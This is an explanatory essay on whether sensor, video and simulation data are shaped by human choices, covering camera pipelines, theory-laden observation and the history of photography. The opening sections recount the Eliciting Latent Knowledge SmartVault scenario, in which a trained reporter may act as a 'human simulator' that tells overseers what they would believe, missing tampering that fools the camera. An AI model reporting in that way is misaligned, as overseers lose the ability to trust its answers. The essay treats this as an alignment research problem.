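# Human choices embedded in supposedly raw sensor, video and simulation data

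## What is a predictor trained on raw observations, and why does it matter whether the data are raw?

Some thought experiments in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, concern a machine that learns about the world only by predicting sensor readings. Nobody tells it that a patch of pixels is a dog, or even that dogs exist. It might become very good at prediction by using concepts that no human shares, and people would then struggle to find out what it had learned. One objection is that the sensor readings were never free of human influence, because people designed the camera, decided where to put it and chose which recordings to keep. The strength of this objection depends on what those choices put into the data and what the machine learns from it.

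### The SmartVault

The standard version of the thought experiment comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. A diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and anti-theft machinery. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates it, and the owners watch through a camera.

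The core of the system is a predictor, a model trained to predict future observations. It takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow if the system took those actions. The system searches through many action sequences, a second model scores the predicted videos the way a human judge would, and the system carries out the sequence with the best score.

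Developers train the predictor by giving it recorded video up to some moment, comparing its prediction of the next frames with the actual frames, and adjusting its parameters to reduce the difference. This is called self-supervised learning because the training task comes from the data themselves. The recordings are raw observations in the sense that they reach the model without labels, captions or any other human description.

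The problem is that some plans look good on camera but are actually bad. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the lens that shows the diamond in its place, and then takes the diamond. The predicted video looks fine, so the owners approve the plan. Yet the predictor could hardly have got that video right without taking the screen into account somewhere in its computation, so Christiano and colleagues write that it "knows" about the tampering. They don't define knowledge formally, but they list some informal signs of it, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and thereby improves the model's predictions. Extra cameras would help only until some plan fooled all of them, so they look for a way to extract the knowledge directly from the predictor.

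The proposed tool is a reporter, a component trained to answer questions using the information in the predictor's internal computation. Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, and hope it also answers correctly when people cannot tell what happened.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator answers by mapping the predictor's own variables onto human concepts. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. Their answers match on the training scenes because people understood those scenes, so the training score can't distinguish them. But when the screen is in front of the lens and they are asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If the people who label the scenes sometimes make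 mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

### When the variables do not line up

The difficulty of building a direct translator depends on how much the predictor's ontology differs from the human's. An ontology here is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or model uses to represent the world. Christiano and colleagues picture both the human and the predictor as reasoning with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables feeding into it. They accept this simplification because they want a method that works even in the worst case.

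In their example, the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for every (x, y, z) position, which records whatever is there. A cube ten metres on a side, cut into one-centimetre cells, would need a billion of these variables, none of which represents the diamond's location. The reporter can still translate easily by searching the positions until it finds the diamond, checking which of the human's options covers that position, and setting the human's variable to that option. Translation between two ontologies can therefore be simple even when one is vastly larger than the other.

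The example is easier than it looks, because "diamond" is already a value that the predictor's variables can take. If the values were types of atom, the translator would also have to recognise a diamond in an arrangement of carbon. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's internal variables do not correspond in any simple way to human concepts.

An appendix to the report works through a more exact example, set in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Observers in this world never see individual cells, only total cell counts for 1000 by 1000 grids. The predictor has learned the underlying rules. It starts with possible complete histories of the grid, discards those that contradict the counts so far, and predicts from the rest. The humans in this world think in terms of objects. They recognise one type of size 5 that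 moves diagonally and another of size 13 that moves along rows or columns, and they classify whatever confuses them as "active" or "stable". The predictor and the humans receive the same counts and differ only in their models of what produces them.

A mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours is usually pictured as an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful for making up examples but unlikely to come true, and they expect that translation would be comparatively easy if it did. A mismatch could also run the other way, with an AI that forecasts social events from high-level principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the model's working parts are not anything a human would recognise as abstractions. In a footnote they sketch some possibilities, such as rules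 of thumb about how to think that are interwoven with beliefs about the world, but they also find it plausible that AI cognition will turn out to be familiar. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay on disagreements about AI risk, describes the most extreme case, in which a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long in the system's internal language to fit inside the system.

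The length of the translation matters because it affects whether training finds the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, or the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions from video. That model may be large, but its size depends on people, not on how elaborate the predictor is. The direct translator can keep growing as the predictor becomes more elaborate. For example, if the predictor represents solid bodies, a short mapping is enough to report how many people are in the room. The mapping may get longer if the predictor represents molecules instead, and longer again for atoms and then fields. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the direct translator when the predictor has a small ontology close to our own, but it favours the human simulator when the mismatch is large enough.

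Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right correspondence between the two sets of variables ontology identification. They were very unsure how much of the whole problem it makes up, and mentioned both 50% and 5% of the remaining difficulty as possibilities. A shared ontology would not solve the whole problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) rule out mismatch by giving every variable in the environment a unique name and letting each question refer to a variable by that name. They still prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. A mismatch makes a human simulator more likely, but training can produce one without it.

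### Why footage rather than text

A language model learns from sentences that people wrote using their own concepts. Representing diamonds, theft and ownership helps it predict the next word in a story about a stolen diamond. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a theoretical paper on what next-word prediction can recover, makes the strong claim that language models emulate humans' compressed model of the world rather than the physical world itself. Captions have a similar effect on image models. The discussion around *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a research proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a self-supervised system that must predict the English caption beneath a picture. To do that well, the system essentially has to understand the picture in terms of English-language abstractions.

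Unlabelled video contains no such target. The predictor is scored on pixels, so it can use any internal variables that predict the pixels accurately. This is the main reason to think a mismatch is more likely with sensor data than with text. Some pessimists about AI accept the part of the argument about text. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI, says that training on human data makes human-like concepts more salient to a model, but that this "doesn't help much" in giving the model good motives.

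The difference between training on raw observations and training on human-written text is one of degree. Christiano and colleagues use a large language model to show what a messy mismatch between a model's concepts and a human's might be like. They recognised some of the structures they saw in it but not many others, even though the model was trained on text written by people.

The source of the data may matter less if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth, holds that a wide variety of learners will converge on the same abstractions because those are the useful ways to summarise the world. A video predictor might then arrive at something like "diamond" unaided. *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, a call for research on the hypothesis, notes that if it is true, there is a limit to how hard translation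 can get, and that language models are especially likely to benefit because they learn from natural language. But *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a survey of the arguments, concludes that how far an AI's abstractions converge on ours will probably depend heavily on how closely its input data and knowledge match our own.

### The objection, weak and strong

If it matters whether the input data match, it also matters that people shaped the video. The closest published statement of this objection comes from computer vision. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that data without labels can still contain human supervision. An object is in the middle of a photograph because a photographer aimed at it, and the photograph is in the dataset because someone chose to include it. In Lao's view, the intentions behind these choices supervise the model. Lao wants researchers to disclose such influences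 and does not discuss alignment. Lao also accepts that some of the useful regularities in unlabelled data come from geometry and motion rather than from people.

Applied to the SmartVault, the objection has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that every dataset bears traces of human choices, meaning statistical regularities that those choices leave in the data, whether or not they correspond to human concepts. Data are human-shaped if their content or format would have differed had people made other choices about sensing, viewpoint, selection or variables. The strong form is that these choices lead a predictor trained on the footage to represent the world with something like a human ontology.

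The weak form does not imply the strong one, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a film crew never works in winter. Its footage contains no snow, so a predictor trained on it will probably have no variable for snow. The crew's habits would then have changed the model's ontology without passing any human concept into it. A frame rate of thirty images per second is also a trace of human choice, but it doesn't correspond to any way people divide up the world. The centred object in Lao's example is a better candidate for the strong form, because the photographer chose where to point the camera based on an idea of what counts as a thing.

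People shape data by five main routes:

- Sensor and format: engineers decide what a device registers and how it stores the result, and users then settle into habits, so that camera settings in common image datasets cluster at a few values, as *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark of capture conditions, shows.
- Viewpoint and framing: photographers prefer a clear view, which is why internet photographs contain fewer partly hidden objects than people see from moment to moment, according to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025).
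- Selection of recordings: someone decides what to record and what to keep, and even dense collections come out uneven, as Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord (2025), in *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data*, found for street imagery of 28 cities.
- Human-made things in view: roads, doors, printed signs and the SmartVault itself have the form that people gave them, whoever or whatever operates the camera.
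- The variables of simulators: when the data come from a simulated world, programmers have already decided what that world consists of, for instance solid bodies with a mass and a position.

Evidence for the weak form can come from the data alone. The strong form concerns the inside of the trained model, so researchers usually test it with a probe, a small classifier that shows what information the model's internal activations carry. They freeze the model, run it on labeled examples, record the activations and train the classifier to recover the labels from them. Computer vision researchers routinely use a version called linear evaluation. Lao uses it to compare models from the self-supervised DINO family, whose scores on the ImageNet categories rise as developers add pictures dominated by a single object and drop when the training data are more generic. Other probes don't use labels, and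 *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models for stronger oversight, cites earlier work that found directions in activation space that carry information about truth.

Probes have limits that matter for the strong form. A probe trained on human labels can detect only concepts that people have labels for, so it will miss any concepts in the model that are alien to us. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the model, but the model may not use it. And if a probe finds "cup" in a video predictor, it doesn't show where the model got the concept. The model could have learned it from photographers' habit of putting cups in the middle of the picture, or from the way a cup moves in one piece when somebody picks it up, which would happen in front of any camera.

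## Can any data be raw?

Historians and philosophers of science were debating whether data can be free of human influence long before video prediction models existed, and most now think it can't. Geoffrey Bowker, who studies how scientists keep records, wrote in *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005) that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". Keith Taber's web page *raw data should be carefully cooked* quotes the full sentence, which ends with the advice that "data should be cooked with care". Bowker wanted people to acknowledge that data have been prepared, not to distrust them.

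Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson open their introduction to Gitelman's essay collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013) with the first half of Bowker's sentence. They note that people talk about collecting, entering, storing, processing and mining data, and finally interpreting them. They argue that interpretation starts much earlier, because collecting data already requires some. Someone who counts cars on a bridge has to decide beforehand whether a motorcycle is a car. Gitelman and Jackson compare the problem to sorting papers into bins. You have to pick the bins before you have seen all the papers, then you find that some papers belong in two bins, and you end up adding one for "miscellaneous".

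This argument works best for tables with named columns. Engineers designed cameras to divide a scene into pixels and frames, but those divisions don't follow the outlines of things people have words for, such as cars and motorcycles.

The word "data" is the plural of the Latin *datum*, a thing given. Daniel Rosenberg, a historian with a chapter in the same collection, argues that data has long meant whatever is given before an argument starts. Tempini (2013), in *Book Review*, quotes his line "Facts are ontological, evidence is epistemological, data is rhetorical". A claim that turns out to be false was never a fact, but false data are still data. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *The history of data-as-rhetoric* (2016), wondered whether he had misunderstood this, since it seemed so misleading. But it does match how scientists talk. When a thermometer turns out to be broken, they call its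 readings bad data.

Whether something counts as data therefore depends on what someone uses it for. Another chapter describes how the Grimké sisters, who campaigned against slavery in the United States, collected advertisements for runaway slaves from Southern newspapers. Slave owners had placed the advertisements to get people back, and the sisters used them as data in the case against slavery. A predictor's training footage is also data in Rosenberg's sense, even if it shows the thief's screen instead of the diamond and so gives a false picture of the room.

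### Theory in a thermometer

The philosophers of science Norwood Russell Hanson, in 1958, and Thomas Kuhn, in 1962, came to a similar view. They argued that observation is theory-laden, meaning that what scientists observe depends partly on theories they already accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) gives the example of taking a patient's temperature. The doctor sees the top of a column of mercury beside a mark. To treat this as the patient's temperature, the doctor has to rely on claims about how mercury responds to heat and how heat passes from the patient to the glass. If those claims are false, the reading is poor evidence, even if the doctor has never thought about them.

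Philosophers use "theory-laden" for several different claims, and the differences matter for video. One claim is that theory guides what people measure. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian, who thinks the stone is falling but held back by the string, would record its weight, the height it started from and how long it took to come to rest. Galileo would record the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. Both sets of measurements would be correct, but nobody could work out Galileo's law of the pendulum from the Aristotelian's.

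Instruments also have theory built into them. A thermometer maker might mark the freezing and boiling points of water on a glass tube and divide the space between them into a hundred equal degrees. This assumes that the liquid in the tube expands evenly as it warms. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, reports that thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agree at 0 and 100, but that when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

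Finally, theory can affect how people describe a reading. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested gases by running a sample into a tube over water, adding nitric oxide and noting how far the water level moved. They reported the same water levels but described what they had measured differently. Priestley thought burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and he took the change in level to show how much of it the gas contained. Lavoisier, who came to reject phlogiston, took the change to show how much free oxygen there was.

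Raw observations carry no description, so the theories and concepts of the person who recorded them can't reach a model through words, which would be the most direct route. Both can still reach it through the choice of what to measure and the design of the instrument.

An instrument that relies on a theory can still produce evidence against that theory. Each of the three thermometers relies on the assumption that its liquid expands evenly. If all three liquids did, the readings would match all the way up the scale. They don't match, so at least two of the liquids expand unevenly.

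A more famous case is the experiment of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley. Michelson wanted to measure how fast the Earth moves through the aether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The apparatus sent light along two arms at right angles and brought the beams back together, which produced a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If the Earth was moving through the aether, the fringes should have shifted as the apparatus turned. The expected shift did not appear, and physicists came to treat the result as evidence against the aether, even though the experiment had assumed the aether existed. Often the reasoning doesn't even look circular, because an observation can rest on different theories from the one it tests, as Kosso (1998) points out in *Observation*. For example, a fever chart depends on a theory about mercury, and a doctor can use it to test a theory about malaria.

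The designer of an instrument has a lot of control over what kind of reading it gives, but much less over the value. For example, the designer of a medical thermometer chooses to measure temperature, but whether it reads 37°C or 39°C depends mostly on the patient.

### Readings and melting points

Bogen and Woodward (1988) argue in *Saving the Phenomena* that the dispute over theory-laden observation matters less than it seems to, because scientific theories mostly don't try to explain observations. The paper distinguishes data, such as individual thermometer readings, from phenomena, which are stable features of the world such as the melting point of lead. Data are evidence for phenomena, and theories explain the phenomena.

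A standard way to measure the melting point of lead is to put a little powdered metal into a very thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and note the reading when the tube changes colour. Repeated readings vary because there is always some gap between the lead and the sensor, and nobody can spot the exact moment when melting starts. If the many small causes of error act independently, are about equal in size, raise the reading as often as they lower it, and add together, the readings will roughly follow a normal distribution, and their mean will be a good estimate of the true melting point. With *n* independent readings whose standard deviation is *s*, the standard error of the mean is *s*/√*n*, so a hundred times as many readings make the estimate ten times as precise. The experimenter might report 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, a figure that need not match any single reading.

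Bogen and Woodward see no benefit in calling this calculation "theory-laden observation". The practical problems are statistical ones, such as whether the assumptions about error hold and how far off the estimate is likely to be. On their account, the experimenter's choices and habits affect the data throughout, but very little of that influence needs to remain in the estimated melting point. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human-made data can only tell us about humans.

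Averaging over more data helps less with a video predictor, because human choices about footage can introduce systematic error. Averaging cancels out errors that go in both directions, but it doesn't correct a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. Similarly, if camera operators never film into the sun, another million clips from the same operators won't fill the gap.

The other reason is that the physicist wants the melting point and can ignore the tube, while the predictor has to predict the readings themselves, including blur, glare and anything else the recording process adds. Where these effects follow a pattern, a predictor that models the camera as well as the scene will score better than one that models only the scene. In the SmartVault, the frames are the data and the diamond's location is the phenomenon.

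### The pencil of nature

Photography is the obvious test case for raw data because people at first took photographs to be raw recordings. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of its inventors, called his book about the process *The Pencil of Nature*. The title suggests that light does the drawing and no artist is needed. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the ideal that observers should hold back and leave the picture to a machine. They date its rise in the sciences to the middle of the nineteenth century, when photography was also spreading. Under a different ideal, a knowledgeable observer was supposed to look at many irregular specimens and draw the perfect type behind them.

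In 1875, Arthur Worthington was studying the splashes of falling drops. He lit each splash with a flash, tried to hold the image in his eye, and drew it. His drawings showed rays spreading evenly from the centre, but when he switched to photography in 1894, the splashes turned out to be irregular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he went back to the old drawings and found that some did show lopsided splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents. The camera kept one human influence out of the record, which was Worthington's idea of what a splash should look like.

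In *Photography, Vision, and Representation*, Snyder and Allen (1975) argue against the idea that objects simply print their own image on film. A round lens produces a round image that fades at the edges. Painters had used cameras as drawing aids for more than two hundred years before anyone found a way to record the image permanently, and by the early nineteenth century portable cameras had a square or rectangular glass that showed only the central part of the image. The conventions of painting had thus affected the camera's design before photography existed. The choice of lens, focus, exposure and position also changes the picture. The manufacturer of a cheap snapshot camera has already made most of these choices, and the owner may not know that they exist.

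Photo processing has its own conventions. Snyder and Allen mention that the labs of their day set their colour printing machines on the assumption that every picture averages about 18 percent grey. When a photograph didn't fit this assumption and printed badly, the labs called it "subject failure".

The photofinish at a racecourse is a striking example. The camera has no shutter. Film moves steadily past a thin vertical slit that faces the finish line, so each horse registers on the film as it crosses. The picture shows the horses at the same place at different moments, although it looks like a snapshot of them at different places at the same moment. Its horizontal axis represents time, and every point in it shows the finish line. The operators usually match the speed of the film to the speed of the horses' images, because otherwise the horses would look stretched or squashed, which might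 upset the crowd. People choose the film speed to suit human eyes, but the choice doesn't affect the order of the horses.

Snyder and Allen also say that every photograph has a point of view, even if the camera went off by accident when somebody dropped it. This is true because any camera has to be somewhere, but it doesn't mean that a person chose the point of view. The fall determined the angle of the dropped camera's picture, although people designed the camera to produce a rectangular frame.

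The philosopher Kendall Walton defended the realism of photographs in *Transparent Pictures* (1984), while accepting that photographers control and interpret what they show. He even claimed that we literally see our dead relatives when we look at photographs of them. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin explain the reasoning in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If your ancestor had been smiling instead of frowning, the photograph would have looked different, regardless of what anyone believed. A painter who wrongly believed that she was smiling would have painted a smile, while a photographer with the same false belief would still have captured the frown. Someone drawing by hand can even ignore the subject, as in Catharine Abell's example of a person who draws a mountain from a stock formula while standing in front of a real one.

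Edwin Martin objected that seismographs and footprints are as mechanical as photographs, yet nobody sees an earthquake by looking at a seismograph's trace. Walton replied in *Looking Again through Photographs*. Their dispute matters little here because a predictor doesn't need to see anything through its data in Walton's sense. It can learn from a seismograph as well as from a camera, as long as the record depends on what happened.

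Walton's claims about the camera are compatible with those of Snyder and Allen, who criticize photographic automatism. An image can be written as *I* = *f*(*S*, *C*), where *S* is the scene and *C* is the camera's position, settings and processing. Snyder and Allen show how much the image changes with *C* when *S* is fixed, while Walton keeps *C* fixed and varies *S*. The photographer's beliefs are not an input to this function. They can affect a picture only if the photographer acts on them by changing *C*, changing the scene (asking people to smile, for instance), or choosing which pictures to keep.

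This limits the objection that humans shape the data. A photographer's concept of a cup can show up only as a pattern across many pictures, in where the cups tend to be and which cups people photograph, because it can't get into a pixel directly.

### When "all data are cooked" is a truism

The obvious complaint about this literature is that everybody already agrees that data are never raw. Gitelman and Jackson half concede the point. They call the claim a truism, doubt that anyone could disagree, and intend their book's title as a friendly reminder rather than a thesis. Natural scientists don't seem to need the reminder. In a 2016 post on CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, a researcher studying how Rice University faculty handle their data described being surprised by how widely the natural scientists accepted the claim.

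If all data are cooked, calling one dataset cooked doesn't distinguish it from any other. The label applies equally to an honest measurement and a forged one, because both are human products. The truism that all data are cooked is also only the weak form of the objection, so it can't support the strong form.

It is more useful to ask which choice people made, how large its effect is, and what it affects than to ask whether data are raw. For example, using water instead of mercury in a thermometer changes a reading in the middle of the scale by 24 degrees, while using alcohol changes it by 6. The choice of liquid makes no difference at the freezing and boiling points. All three thermometers also rise together at every point in the table, so any of them can show which of two of those temperatures is hotter.

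A choice can also strongly affect the data without passing on the idea behind it. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses on clay tablets to make astrological predictions, so they chose what to record for astrological reasons. Modern scientists have used the same records to test explanations of why the Earth's day is getting longer, without adopting the belief in omens. They needed a lot of background knowledge to work out what the Babylonians had assumed, but they could look for it outside the tablets. A predictor trained only on footage has no other source of information about the people behind the camera.

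## What do sensors and file formats build into the data?

Engineers who never see the scene decide what the sensor responds to, how software turns its readings into a picture, and which parts of the picture the file can do without. They make most of these decisions to make the result look right to a human viewer. A predictor trained on video receives the finished frames, usually with no record of what the processing removed.

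### From the lens to the file

Projecting a three-dimensional scene through a lens onto a flat sensor discards the distance to each object. The lens also adds colours that were not in the scene. Glass bends different wavelengths by different amounts, so the colours don't line up perfectly and edges can get a thin green or magenta fringe, called chromatic aberration. The fringe doesn't benefit viewers, but how much of it remains depends on how good a lens the manufacturer was willing to pay for.

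A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn light into electric charge but cannot distinguish colours on their own, so manufacturers put a red, green or blue filter over each one. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how phone cameras work, explains that these filters roughly correspond to the three types of cone cell in the human retina. Light has a strength at every wavelength, and the filters reduce this to three numbers. Two lights with different spectra can produce the same three numbers, and no later processing can separate them. Silicon also responds to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Manufacturers normally block it to keep colours accurate, although a camera for inspecting crops would need it.

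Each photodiode has only one colour filter. The usual layout is the Bayer mosaic, proposed by Bryce Bayer at Kodak in 1975, which repeats a tile of two green filters, one red and one blue. The extra green is there because human vision gets most of its fine detail from the middle of the spectrum. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Delbracio and colleagues joke that two thirds of the image is "made up". Photographers call the mosaic data "raw" before this step. In practice, the raw observations in the thought experiments would nearly always be finished video, not mosaic data.

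White balance comes next. People hardly notice that paper is yellower under a lamp than in daylight, because their vision adjusts to the light. The camera's software imitates this by estimating how the light source registers in the red, green and blue channels and dividing every pixel by that estimate. If a white page under a lamp registers as (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) and the estimate for the lamp is the same, the page comes out as (1, 1, 1), which is white. The division removes the lamp's colour, which was evidence about the time of day.

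Manufacturers also adjust colours to taste. Delbracio and colleagues describe "golden eye" experts who tune the processing until pictures have the look people associate with a particular camera. Some companies sell the same camera with different settings in different regions, often with slightly more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. The colours in a dataset may therefore depend partly on where people bought the cameras.

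The sensor can distinguish 1,024 to 16,384 levels of brightness, but the finished file often has only 256, so the software has to merge some of them. Human vision is more sensitive to a small difference between dark tones than to the same difference between bright ones. Cameras therefore apply a curve called gamma encoding, roughly *V* = *L*^(1/2.2), where *L* is the amount of light on a scale from 0 to 1 and *V* is the stored value. Light at 1% of the maximum gets a *V* of 0.12, or level 31 out of 255, instead of the level 3 it would get without the curve. The brighter half of the range gets about 70 levels instead of 128. Common gamma curves closely follow the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens's law of perceived brightness.

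The last step is compression, usually in the JPEG format. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. People are bad at seeing fine detail in colour, so most files store the colour channels at a lower resolution. In the common 4:2:0 scheme, each block of two by two pixels keeps all four of its brightness samples but only one sample from each colour channel. (The name describes a strip four pixels wide and two rows high, which has two samples per colour channel in the first row and no new ones in the second.)

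- Full colour resolution: 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 samples for four pixels, or three per pixel.
- 4:2:0: 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 samples for four pixels, or one and a half per pixel.

For a 12-megapixel picture, the sensor measures only 12 million values. The software estimates another 24 million to make 36 million samples, then drops half of them, leaving 18 million.

The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 samples and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result, which is called quantisation. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the flat tone and 99 for the finest pattern. A flat tone of strength 45 becomes 2.8, rounds to 3, and comes back as 48 when someone opens the file. The finest pattern at the same strength becomes 0.45, rounds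 to 0, and disappears. The steps are generally larger for patterns whose errors people are less likely to notice. Video formats use similar methods, and also save space by describing parts of one frame as shifted copies of another.

Much of a camera's image processing is there for human viewers, and it can make images worse for machines. In *UniISP*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present a system meant to serve both, and argue that ordinary processing loses information that would help with recognition, especially in the dark. In one example, a detector misses a vehicle in the corner of a normally processed image. In *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017) had already questioned whether machines need all these steps. According to *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025), their main finding was that only demosaicing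 and gamma correction are critical for classifying images.

### Skin tones and pitch

Photo labs used a reference picture of a woman, known as a Shirley card, as a standard for how people should look in a print, and adjusted their equipment until her skin looked right. Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* explains that the people in charge of the cards called all the women on them Shirley to simplify classification. The women were anonymous and had light skin and a Western look. Television and cinema had similar reference models, known as Colour Girls and China Girls. Roth (2009), in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, writes that both film emulsions and digital cameras were biased toward light skin. Until recently they rendered other skin tones very poorly, and photographers had to develop ways to compensate.

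The film lost detail in dark skin because of an assumption about whose skin was normal. Human eyesight can't explain the loss, because people can see that detail. The assumption appears in the data only as missing detail in some faces. A predictor trained on such footage would learn to predict the loss, and nothing in the pixels would show whether the film or the faces caused it.

Audio has a close parallel to the tone curve. The pitch that people hear does not rise in proportion to frequency. In 1937 Stevens, the psychologist behind the brightness law, and two colleagues asked listeners to adjust one tone until it sounded half as high as another. They used the answers to construct the mel scale. A common formula for it is *m* = 2595 log₁₀(1 + *f*/700), where *f* is the frequency in hertz. The interval from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the interval from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers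 about 15.

Many speech systems take in sound that engineers have divided into frequency bands of roughly equal width on the mel scale, which measures perceived pitch. The high bands therefore cover a wider range in hertz, and adding up the energy in each one discards differences that listeners would barely hear. This works well for speech but would be a poor way to study bats. An ordinary recording loses most bat calls even before this step, because its sampling rate is chosen to suit human hearing.

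### Networks that found the traces

These small effects matter to a predictor because networks don't ignore them. An early sign of this came from Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. To teach a network about objects without labels, they cut two patches from a photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second had come from. This is easier if you recognise the first patch as a cat's ear. They left a gap between the patches and shifted each one at random by up to seven pixels, so that the network couldn't just match lines that ran from one to the other.

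The network still treated some patches as similar because they came from the same part of a picture. Doersch and colleagues traced this to chromatic aberration. In some cameras the green image comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue ones, so the colour fringes in a patch show where it was relative to the centre of the lens. To check, they trained a network to predict a patch's position in the whole picture. On the tenth of images it predicted best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they shifted green and magenta towards grey, a change people can hardly see, the error rose to 0.321.

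Picking the best tenth makes the network look more accurate than it was, and its accuracy over all images was not very high. But the rise in error after such a small change in colour suggests that the network was using the fringes, which let it solve the task without recognising anything. Once Doersch and colleagues suppressed the fringes, the network learned features that could pick out cats, people and birds in unlabelled photographs. A follow-up, *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), dealt with the fringes by blurring only the colour channels, and justified this with the same weakness in human colour vision that 4:2:0 relies on.

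Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, trained networks to tell mirrored photographs from originals. On Instagram pictures of people, a network was right 92% of the time when they shrank the whole picture to fit, and 80% when they used random crops. Some clues were in the scene, such as writing, shirt buttons and watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist. But the network also relied heavily on the corners of the shrunken pictures. If a picture's size isn't a multiple of the JPEG block size, the incomplete blocks are always at the right and bottom edges.

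Lin and colleagues repeated the test on random coloured noise to separate the effects of the format from those of the scene. They put the noise through demosaicing, JPEG compression or both, and used symmetry to predict when a network could tell mirrored images from originals. Let *T* stand for mirroring an image and *J* for processing it. If *J*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*(*J*(*x*)) for every image *x*, the order doesn't matter, and the processing can't reveal which images were mirrored. The Bayer mosaic is symmetric about the middle of a pixel column, while the JPEG grid is symmetric only about certain lines between columns, so a mirrored image can fit either grid but never both.

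As predicted, the networks did no better than guessing on random crops of noise that had gone through only one of the two steps, and were right 100% of the time on noise that had gone through both. These images contained no objects, no photographer had framed them, and people can't see the difference the networks found.

Resizing also leaves traces, which can help a network tell which collection an image came from. Earlier researchers had trained a network to identify which of three large web collections a photograph came from, and it was right 84.7% of the time, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) suggests that the network may have relied on traces of resizing rather than on what the photographs show. The collections differ in their typical image size, and converting images to a common size leaves patterns that depend on the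 original size. A tiny network with 7,000 parameters had reached 72.4%, which suggests that the task doesn't require understanding the pictures. Networks could still do the task on computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the photographs by content, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. This result may understate the real differences, because a method that looks for a few groups might separate beaches from kitchens but miss subtler differences between the collections.

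File formats don't always leave a usable clue. In an experiment on whether networks can tell if a video is running backwards, the video codec did not reveal the direction.

### What image encoders reveal about the camera

Finding the traces helped the networks in those experiments do their tasks. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 existing encoders trained for general use. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, which other software can use to classify or search for pictures. Some had learned from category labels, some from captions (CLIP is the best known), and some from images alone, such as the DINO family. Ramos and colleagues froze each encoder and trained probes on its output to recover twelve facts about how the picture was taken or processed.

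Researchers recompressed ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings chosen at random (three quality levels combined with two colour resolutions). Guessing would identify the setting 17% of the time, but a probe identified it more than 80% of the time with the best caption-trained encoders. The probe also exceeded 80% for sharpening and resizing, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. It generally did worst with encoders trained on images alone.

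Testing whether encoders detect the camera is harder, because a photograph's subject can reveal what equipment was used. Bird photographers, for instance, use long lenses. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data and put no photographer in both the training and test sets. They also covered the central 95% of each picture, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising what it showed. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The probe passed 20% on every caption-trained encoder and 30% on some of them, but it did not pass 30% on any encoder trained on images alone. This signal is weak, but it comes from only the thin uncovered border of each picture.

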